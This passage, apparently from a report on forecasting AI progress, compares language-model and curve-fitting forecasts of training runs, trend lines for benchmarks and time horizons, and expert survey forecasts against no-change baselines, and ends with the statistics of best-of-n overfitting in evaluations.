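Language models can use information that a curve doesn't contain, such as a description of the experiment. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 to predict two older models' published benchmark scores from descriptions of the tests alone. On results published in 2025, after GPT-5's training data ended, its mean error was 14.8 points, compared with 23.0 for always predicting the average score. GPT-5 clearly beat this very simple baseline, but an error of 15 points is too large for most practical forecasts.

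Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, compared language models with stronger competitors on 682 real training runs. Each forecaster saw the first 20% of a run and predicted eight later points on its curve. Language models also received the run's settings, a description of the experiment and parts of its code. The researchers measured skill against persistence.

The runs included *pretraining*, in which a model first learns from a large body of text, and *fine-tuning*, which adapts it with further examples. Most forecasts for both were of loss. Reward curves from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for good outputs, are much noisier than loss curves.

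| Forecaster | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best curve fitter | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Best of 11 language models | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.43 |

On pretraining runs, LC-PFN was the best curve fitter and matched GPT-5.6 Sol without any information about the experiment. Ordinary power laws and general time-series models scored no more than 0.46. Language models had a larger advantage on reinforcement learning, where the best one, Claude Opus 5, had about a third less error than the best curve fitter. But the winners in the last row were chosen separately for each column after the fact, and another strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored −0.15 on reinforcement learning, worse than persistence.

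The comparison also included NeuNeu's accuracy-only version, which scored 0.35 on pretraining and 0.15 on fine-tuning. It beat persistence but did much worse than LC-PFN, although it had beaten LC-PFN in Hu and colleagues' test. Hu's team designed it to forecast benchmark accuracy, so it may be poorly suited to forecasting loss.

The score of NCPL, another predictor trained on past runs, depends heavily on which runs are held out. Researchers often train models in *sweeps*, sets of runs that differ only in a few settings. NCPL scored 0.79 when its training data included other runs from the same sweep as the test run, and 0.28 when Zhao and colleagues removed them. Much of its apparent skill therefore came from interpolating between nearly identical runs.

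A fourth group of 232 runs came from individual users who had shared their models online, and these runs often had few measurements. Claude Opus 5's skill fell to 0.31 on them and LC-PFN's to 0.07. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail. In one test, language models given all the available information predicted 36% of failures, while a conventional classifier using statistics of the curve predicted 41%.

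### What the extra information contributes

Claude Opus 5's skill on reinforcement learning was 0.33 without the description and code and 0.43 with them, so most of its lead over the curve fitters did not depend on that text. On fine-tuning, adding the text reduced its skill by 0.19.

Related runs helped more. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of the three most similar past runs, excluding those from the same sweep, its error fell by 39%. But FT-PFN, a much smaller specialised curve predictor, did slightly better with the same three curves, with a skill of 0.82 against 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the gain came mainly from the additional data.

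To test whether language models can predict the effect of a change in training, researchers trained 72 small models. In half of them, they froze part of the network after 20% of training, so the loss curves up to that point could not show the effect. Given descriptions of the runs, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which model would finish with lower loss in all 36 pairs. Picking the model with lower loss at the 20% mark was right 46% of the time.

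That baseline had no information about the change, so it could hardly have done better than chance. All 36 pairs also test the same change, freezing part of the network, with different learning rates, schedules and random seeds. Anyone who guessed that freezing would hurt could have ordered them all correctly. The result shows that the language models predicted the effect of this change, but showing that they can generally predict such effects would require a test of many different changes.

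Zhao and colleagues also replayed ten pretraining sweeps to see whether forecasts could save compute. GPT-5.6 Sol chose one run to continue from each sweep. On average, the gap between the chosen run's final loss and the best final loss was within 1% of the sweep's range. A developer following the simple rule of continuing the runs already ahead would have had to keep a quarter of the runs in one group of sweeps and half in the other to do as well. The forecasts therefore reduced total training compute by 33.5% and 42.6% compared with that rule. They did no better than the rule on fine-tuning or reinforcement learning sweeps.

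All the main tests used runs that had already finished, so they were held-out rather than prospective. The closest the study came to a prospective test used 129 runs created after the researchers had trained their own forecaster, a language model with 2 billion parameters. The forecaster scored 0.72 on these runs without further training. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 0.74, and LC-PFN scored 0.64. ExtraTrees, a standard method that averages many decision trees, scored highest at 0.76 after the researchers trained it on earlier runs.

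## Trend models against a straight line

Forecasters outside the laboratories rarely know how much compute or data went into a leading model, so they can't use a scaling law to predict its successor. They do know when each model came out and how it scored, so many forecast future scores by extending the trend over time. The simplest trend to fit is a straight line.

### Fitting a line to release dates

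The forecaster first picks a measure of capability and transforms it so that steady progress forms a straight line. For the time horizon, METR fits a line to the logarithm:

ln h = a + b·d

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date and the doubling time is ln 2 / b. A benchmark score s can't exceed 100%, so forecasters usually fit a logistic curve, which is a straight line on a different scale:

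ln(s / (1 − s)) = a + b·d

On this scale, a rise from 50% to 80% is as large as one from 80% to 94%, so the forecast levels off near the top.

The forecaster also has to choose which models to include. Most trends use only *frontier* models, those that scored higher than every earlier model. The starting date can matter even more, as the table of METR's estimates from January 2026 shows. The last column extends each trend from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes to one working month (167 hours), which is about five doublings away.

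| Models included | Doubling time | Time to a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 2.7 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 1.8 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1.2 years |

The choice of tasks matters too. On METR's previous task suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131.

An error in the slope shifts a forecast more than an error in the level. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* illustrates this with OpenAI's o1, which has a horizon of 39 minutes. If the true horizon were half as long, models would reach a one-month horizon 0.6 years later, whereas if the doubling time were twice as long, they would reach it 4.8 years later.

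In the nine months after METR published its trend line, which had a doubling time of seven months, horizons grew about sixfold, or 2.6 doublings, according to METR (2026). The line implied 1.3 doublings and persistence implied none, so the line had half of persistence's error. A line fitted to the 2024 models alone, with a doubling time of 143 days, would have come closer, with 1.9 doublings. METR had put little confidence in that recent trend because it was based on so few models.

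### A forecast for January 2026

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tested whether more elaborate methods could beat a curve fitted directly to dates. They compared six ways of predicting benchmark scores. Two fitted a logistic curve directly to release date or training compute. The other four first predicted a measure of general ability from date or compute, then predicted the score from that measure. The measure was either a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers, or PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's scores across several benchmarks.

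The backtest used 38 models and six benchmarks. The researchers split the models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the *root mean square error* (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, for frontier models. An RMSE of 0.10 corresponds to 10 percentage points.

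| Route to the score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Using PC-1 as an intermediate step cut the forecast error by a third compared with using the date alone, and using Elo cut it by about a quarter. These gains are uncertain because few models were on the frontier and some test windows covered only two months. The comparison doesn't include a persistence baseline, which assumes no change and could be hard to beat over such a short period.

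Pimpale and colleagues then published forecasts for January 2026 on three benchmarks that expert surveys have also covered. They based the forecasts on Elo ratings because nearly all leading models had public ones. They made separate forecasts for different levels of *elicitation*, the work put into the prompts, tools and software around a model. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, they expected the best agents to solve 87% and lightly elicited ones 54%.

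The best score by then was 80.9%, which Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The forecast of 87% was 6.1 points too high, or 4.1 points using the 85% that the paper gives in one place. When Pimpale and colleagues made the forecast, the best public agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.2%. Predicting no change from that score would have been 18.7 points too low, about three times the forecast's error. The researchers had warned that their forecast might be too low because it ignored the growing use of compute while models answer. It was too high instead, although flawed tasks in the benchmark may have held scores down.

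This was a prospective test that outsiders could check, unlike OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4. But it doesn't show that using Elo improved the forecast, because there was no matching forecast from dates alone to compare it with.

The other forecasts are harder to score. The 54% figure applies to a simple agent limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task, so checking it properly would require running newer models in the same setup. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, the forecasts were 66% and 55%, but developers allow different numbers of attempts when they report results.

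For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, Pimpale and colleagues predicted an average score of 0.73, where 1 is the expert baseline. METR (2026) later reported a different measure, the share of runs that match the average result of human experts after about eight hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average pass rate of 25% on the four public tasks it did not always pass. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 97% on the same tasks. January fell between the two releases, so moving the target date of a January forecast by a few weeks could have changed how accurate it looked.

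### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI tested whether a curved or broken trend predicts progress better than a straight line. It used four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, models get five attempts to write working code without outside tools. The next table lists the candidate curves from slowest to fastest implied growth.

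| Curve | Predicted value at time t |
|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt |
| Two lines | Separate lines for reasoning models and all others |
| Line with a possible break | a + bt, with one change if the data justify it |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) |

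*Reasoning models* are trained to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI fits the curves to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line on that measure means exponential growth. The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

Epoch AI compared the curves by *expanding-window cross-validation*, a series of backtests each fitted to one more observation than the last. Before running the comparison, it chose the RMSE over the six months after the fitting data as the main score.

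In an invented example, models released in months 0, 3, 6 and 9 score 100, 102, 104 and 106 on an index. Reasoning models then appear in months 12, 15, 18 and 21 and score 112, 116, 121 and 123. The best single line through the data up to month 15 rises by 3.2 points every three months and predicts 117.9 and 121.1 for the next two models. A separate line through the first two reasoning models predicts 120 and 124. The table gives the six-month RMSE for three successive windows.

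| Data up to | Persistence | Single line | Two lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 9 | 8.2 | 5.1 | Not enough data |
| Month 12 | 7.0 | 4.1 | Not enough data |
| Month 15 | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.0 |

On Epoch AI's real data, two lines predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, the fourth measure, a single line did best, possibly because developers have not trained models for such restricted conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

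A forecaster in early 2024 could not have chosen the two-line form, because OpenAI didn't release o1-preview, an early reasoning model, until that September. She would have extended a single line across the break, as in the first row of the invented example, where the error is largest. Fitting a line with a possible break doesn't require labeling the models, but it too can capture the break only after it has appeared in the data.

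Almost all new frontier models are now reasoning models, so a two-line forecast for the next one is just a straight line through models since late 2024. Epoch AI's result is therefore better evidence for starting the line later than for using a more complex curve. Several accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, and Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The three measures on which progress sped up all concern programming or mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have concentrated their training.

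### Exponential or sigmoid

METR fits an exponential to its time horizons, but they could also be the early part of a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that flattens. METR rejects the sigmoid because it sees no sign of slowing and because small changes in early data can produce very different fitted ceilings.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models:

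h = γ / (1 + e^−(δ₁d + δ₂))

Here γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and timing. The fitted *inflection point*, after which the horizon's monthly gains shrink, is 6 June 2025. The sigmoid's mean squared error was about a twelfth of the exponential's.

That comparison gives the sigmoid an advantage. Ge and colleagues fitted it to the horizons themselves, while METR fitted the exponential to their logarithms. If a curve predicts twice the true horizon, the error is two seconds for GPT-2 but 110 minutes for o3. On a logarithmic scale these errors are equal. Without the logarithm, which curve fits better depends on the latest few models. The sigmoid also has three adjustable constants to the exponential's two, and both errors were measured on the data used to fit the curves. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say they want to show that exponential forecasts are fragile,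 not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

Later measurements count against Ge and colleagues' single sigmoid. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, here around June 2025. The frontier models released on either side of that date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes on the old task suite, which implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes on the same suite. METR published that result in December 2025, before Ge and colleagues' paper came out, but the paper's data stopped one model earlier. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this result alone couldn't rule out a plateau. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours on the newer suite.

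Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which is harder to reject. It multiplies one sigmoid for basic ability by a term containing another for reasoning:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The reasoning part has its inflection point in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then flattens, unless a new breakthrough adds another factor. Reliable horizon measurements for models released from late 2026 onwards could distinguish the two forecasts. A 16-hour horizon would pass 50 hours within a year if it doubled every seven months, but would barely change on a plateau.

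### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR's task suite can't yet provide those measurements. METR said in a progress report (2026) that even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated, and in May it added the warning about values above 16 hours. To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. METR has human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it relies on estimates for the others. METR calculates that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

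With so few hard tasks, results on easy tasks can change the horizon considerably. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks. A logistic curve has to slope more gently to fit those failures, which moves its 50% point towards longer tasks. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changes only improved the model's results. Removing the public tasks cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done so well on RE-Bench.

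METR also tried other curves relating success to task length. It held out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted each model's success on that family. A simpler version of its usual curve, with one slope for all models instead of a separate slope for each, predicted success best.

The confidence intervals for horizons often extend by a factor of two in both directions. Many of these errors come from tasks that are unusually easy or hard for their length. They affect all models alike, so the slope of the trend is more reliable than any single value. But errors near the limit of what the suite can measure mainly affect the newest models, which does change the slope. One more measurement near that limit therefore can't settle whether growth has slowed. METR would need to test several generations of models on tasks that take people several days or weeks.

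### A cyber trend that models outran

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, fits a similar line to cybersecurity tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a target system. It measures the 80% time horizon and limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results are comparable over time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026, AISI had revised this to 4.7 months, or 5.9 times a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend implied.

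AISI had checked whether its February estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each model in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. No single past result therefore determined the line, but that didn't mean the next model would fall on it. AISI says the line is not a prediction, so it did not make a failed forecast, but anyone who had used the line to predict would have been too low both times.

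Persistence would have done even worse. An accelerating curve might have done better than the line, but a forecaster would have had to choose one before the new models appeared, and Epoch AI's results show that many such curves can fit the same past data.

The size of the miss is uncertain. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and it is developing harder tests.

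## Expert forecasts against no change and trend

People who forecast AI progress can use information that a trend line ignores, such as how hard laboratories are training for a particular benchmark, but they can also read too much into a single announcement. Several surveys and tournaments now have outcomes, so we can check whether human judgement beats persistence, which predicts no change, or a trend line.

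### The 2025 survey

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Five of the questions asked what the best score on a benchmark would be. The benchmarks included OSWorld, which consists of ordinary computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, and FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems.

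While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that scored much higher on two of the benchmarks. Epoch AI lists the best scores before and after that announcement alongside the forecasts and outcomes.

| Benchmark | Best score before o3 | Best score after o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
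| Cybench | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The next table gives the errors in percentage points on the four benchmarks that use percentages. These errors are calculated from the figures above, and Epoch AI did not publish them.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | No change from scores after o3 | No change from scores before o3 |
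|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.1 | 9.2 | 25.9 |
| Cybench | 20.0 | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| OSWorld | 12.6 | 48.1 | 48.1 |
| FrontierMath | 0.7 | 16.7 | 38.7 |
| Mean | 10.1 | 30.3 | 39.9 |

The median forecast therefore has a skill of 0.67 against the baseline from the later scores and 0.75 against the one from the earlier scores, where skill is the share of the baseline's error that the forecast removes. Neither baseline matches what every respondent knew, because 138 of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard answered before the o3 announcement and 275 after it, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

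On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast barely beat predicting no change from o3's score. But o3 reached 71.7% by taking the best of five attempts, and the survey accepted only single attempts. The best valid score in December 2024 was 62%, and predicting no change from it would have missed by 18.9 points. The Cybench starting score was also wrong, because the organisers didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The two corrections nearly cancel out, and with both applied, the average error from predicting no change is 30.2 points and the skill is still 0.67.

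The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. Binksmith and colleagues note that o3's 24% was already above the median forecast from people who answered before the announcement. Epoch AI found that people who answered afterwards overestimated the final result. The overall median fell between the two groups' forecasts and was within a percentage point of the outcome.

Some respondents' explanations show how extra information can mislead. On Cybench, many expected laboratories to avoid reporting high scores that might attract scrutiny, and the forecast was 20 points too low. On SWE-bench, some correctly pointed out that laboratories were training specifically for the benchmark, but the forecast was still too high.

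### Why beating no change is easy

Persistence, which predicts no change, misses by the full amount of any rise. A forecast beats it by predicting a rise greater than zero and less than twice the actual one. Cybench and OSWorld scores rose so much that any forecast above the starting score, even 100%, would have beaten persistence. A skill of 0.67 therefore shows that respondents expected large gains and were roughly right about their size, but a trend line might have done the same.

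The survey materials include earlier scores for two benchmarks, which are enough to draw a crude trend for each. On RE-Bench, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June and October 2024, scored 0.39 and 0.61. A straight line through those scores reaches 1.38 by the end of 2025, which is 0.25 above the actual score, while the median forecast was 0.03 below it.

On OSWorld, the best score rose from 12.24% in April 2024 to 24.5% later that year. A logistic curve fitted to these two scores gives different results depending on the date of the second, which the survey materials do not give. If it dates from December, the curve reaches 54% at the end of 2025 and does worse than the median forecast of 60%. If it dates from October, the curve reaches 70% and does much better than the forecast. Two scores are too few to settle whether the curve beats the forecast, and anyone choosing between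 the dates now already knows the actual score for the end of 2025.

A trend forecast published in advance is a fairer baseline. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for January 2026, based on Elo ratings, cover three of the same benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Survey median | Trend forecast | Survey outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |

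In this small sample, the fitted trend was slightly closer to the outcome than the survey of 421 people on the first two benchmarks, which are scored as percentages. The survey was much closer on RE-Bench, but those figures may not be comparable, because the survey allowed a system to keep the best of many attempts and the outcome covers only five of the seven tasks.

### Revenue, risk levels and public concern

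The survey also asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion, a miss of $14.4 billion. A forecast of no change from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion would have missed by $25.7 billion, so the median forecast's skill was 0.44.

The forecasts were too low partly because the starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion.

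A trend fitted to the revenue figures in the survey materials would have come closer than the median forecast. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, a factor of 2.25 in eight months. Another sixteen months of growth at that rate gives $18.2 billion. Anthropic's revenue was $0.1 billion in September 2023 and on course for $1 billion at the end of 2024, and growth at the same rate gives $6.3 billion a year later. With xAI left at $0.1 billion, the total is $24.6 billion, which is $5.8 billion too low, compared with $14.4 billion too low for the median forecast.

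This calculation also benefits from hindsight. OpenAI's revenue grew only from $3.4 billion to $3.6 billion between June and August 2024, and a forecaster who extended that rate would have predicted less than $6 billion for the company.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third in the survey, made similar mistakes. She registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, a week before the o3 announcement. She overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, but predicted revenue of about $17 billion. A high rank shows only that a forecaster did better than the other respondents, who may all have made the same mistakes.

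For public concern, no change was a better forecast than the experts' median. The experts predicted what percentage of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The share had averaged 0.45% from March to December 2024, the median forecast was 2%, and the outcome was about 0.625%. The no-change forecast missed by less than 0.2 percentage points and the median forecast by almost 1.4. The experts had correctly expected AI to advance quickly, but public opinion shifted much more slowly.

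Four more questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose, and OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion. The Brier score for these three medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Without the 30% forecast, it would be 0.14. In May 2025, the organisers had expected to leave the question behind that forecast unresolved because OpenAI had changed its rating system, so whether the medians beat the 50% baseline depends on the decision to resolve it.

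More than a third of those who answered each numerical question also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Between 70% and 87% of the ranges for benchmark scores contained the outcome, so respondents' uncertainty was about right overall. Only 58% of the ranges for revenue contained the outcome.

### The 2022 tournament

AI Digest recruited respondents to the 2025 survey mainly through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They were not a typical group of experts. People who already expected rapid progress may have been better at forecasting a year in which it happened.

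The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, recruited a different group for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in these fields, and others were *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had outcomes by mid-2025.

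Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities they had assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Of the benchmarks, MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

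| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each result at least twice the probability that superforecasters did. Knowing the field seems to have helped here, although the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions.

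The Institute also compared the forecasters with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either algorithm. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm.

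This is a stronger test of human judgement than the 2025 survey because it includes both baselines and many more questions. But it provides little evidence about AI forecasts specifically. The Institute explains that the algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. For example, experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A forecast of no change is much harder to beat on a question like that than on MATH, so an average over both depends on how many of each the organisers included.

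Earlier forecasters had made the same mistake about AI. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which forecasters predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that many of them thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The result was far into the upper tail of their predictions, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Steinhardt's own forecasts for a later round were much more accurate. MATH performance reached 69.6%, slightly below the middle of his range, and MMLU performance reached 86.4%, somewhat above the middle.

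### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. It describes AI taking over all coding work and then advancing to superintelligence during 2027. Its predictions for 2025 were specific enough to check, and the group checked them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

They measured the *pace of progress*, where 1 means that a quantity moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. Their overall estimate is about 0.65, ranging from 0.58 to 0.66 depending on how they combine the categories. For the 15 individual predictions, they found a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, but they prefer the lower figures because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which they consider less informative about the overall pace.

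Pace can be converted roughly into skill against no change. Suppose that progress is steady and the scenario predicted a change of Δ by some date. At a pace of m, the actual change is mΔ. The scenario misses by |1 − m|Δ and no change misses by mΔ, so:

skill = 1 − |1 − m| / m

The scenario therefore beats no change whenever the pace is above 0.5. A pace of 0.65 corresponds to a skill of about 0.46, but this is only a rough guide to the overall result because the 0.65 combines quantities with very different paces.

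OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. However, the best score on SWE-bench Verified reached only 74.5% by the middle of 2025, while the scenario had it rising from 72% to 85%. The prediction missed by 10.5 points, compared with 2.5 for a forecast of no change.

The pace for coding time horizons depends on which forecast is used. The forecasters had shared a graph with an erroneous curve for the horizon's expected growth at an 80% success rate. Actual progress had a pace of 0.66 relative to that curve and 1.04 relative to a central trajectory from the model they had built in April 2025. The corresponding skills against no change are 0.48 and 0.96.

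Under the strict standard for a prospective test, the pace is 0.66, based on the published curve, because that is the graph readers saw before the outcome. There is a case for using the model's trajectory instead, since a plotting mistake is not evidence about the quality of the reasoning behind a forecast. But that also required choosing one trajectory to represent the model, and the one chosen was a central one among those that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027.

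That choice also affects a comparison with METR's trend. METR's trend line, which doubles every seven months, implied about half as many doublings as occurred. If pace is treated as a ratio of doublings, the curve on the graph implied about one and a half times as many as occurred. The two therefore missed by similar amounts in opposite directions. The model's trajectory would have been almost exact. This comparison is rough because METR's figures are for a 50% success rate and cover a slightly different period.

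The scenario's writers judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace. These predictions are harder to use as evidence because they came without probabilities and the writers graded their own work. The writers call one prediction easy because it was already true when they published the scenario.

The AI Futures Project says its timelines lengthened during 2025. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's timelines slightly again.

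### Forecasts for 2026

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel of AI scientists, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters to forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

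Under the rules, the 2026 outcome is at least 33%, so the forecast is at least 19 points too low. A reader noted in a comment on the report that the set had only 15 problems. The best earlier models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. With a starting score of one in 15, the experts' skill against no change is at most about 0.28. But each problem is worth almost 7 points, so the whole jump comes from four problems.

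Some of the panel's other questions cannot test accuracy in the same way. One asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, so it tests how well experts predict the panel's opinion rather than AI progress. The average expert predicted 23%, which the original report presented as the probability of the scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the Institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

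AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. Its questions cover the state of AI at the end of the year, so nobody can calculate the forecasts' final skill yet. Some outcomes may also be hard to measure. Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon by then is 24 hours, but METR stops treating its measurements as reliable at 16 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel question about the same measure.

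Cotra also forecast that the Epoch Capabilities Index would reach 169. It stood at 154 when she wrote and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so extending that trend by a year gives 169.5. Even if her forecast turns out to be very accurate, it can hardly show a gain over the trend because the two predictions are almost the same.

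## Overfitting the evaluation and the shortage of independent tests

A method can beat its baseline on a test by luck. This is more likely when researchers try many versions of the method and report the best one, and when the test has few independent cases. Research on capability forecasts and interpretability tools often has both problems.

### The best of twenty useless methods

A researcher can overfit an evaluation without training a model on it. Suppose she tests an interpretability tool on four layers of a network, with five prompts for each, and reports the best of the 20 combinations. Or she might fit five curves to a trend from each of four starting dates and report the best of those 20. Even if none of the 20 versions is better than the baseline, their measured gains will differ by chance, and the best one will probably look like an improvement.

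The size of this effect is easy to calculate if the versions are independent and their true gains are all zero. Each measured gain is then pure error, and its typical size is the *standard error*. In units of that standard error, the expected gain of the best of n versions is:

E(best of n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

φ is the normal distribution's bell curve, and Φ(x) is the probability that one version scores below x. The table also gives the chance that at least one useless version passes a test when each has a 5% chance of passing.

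| Versions tried | Expected best, in standard errors | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 23% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 64% |
| 80 | 2.43 | 98% |

Suppose the test has 100 independent yes/no claims, and the difference between the baseline's Brier score and the method's has a standard deviation of 0.15 across claims. The standard error of the average gain is 0.15/√100 = 0.015, so the best of 20 useless versions should appear to reduce the Brier score by 0.028. A real improvement could easily be smaller than that.

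Similar versions inflate the result less because their errors tend to go in the same direction. If every pair of measured gains has a correlation of r, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r). Mishra and colleagues reported their probe's result from the best of 28 layers. That result would be expected to be 2.0 standard errors too high if the layers were independent, but only 0.9 standard errors too high if their correlation were 0.8.

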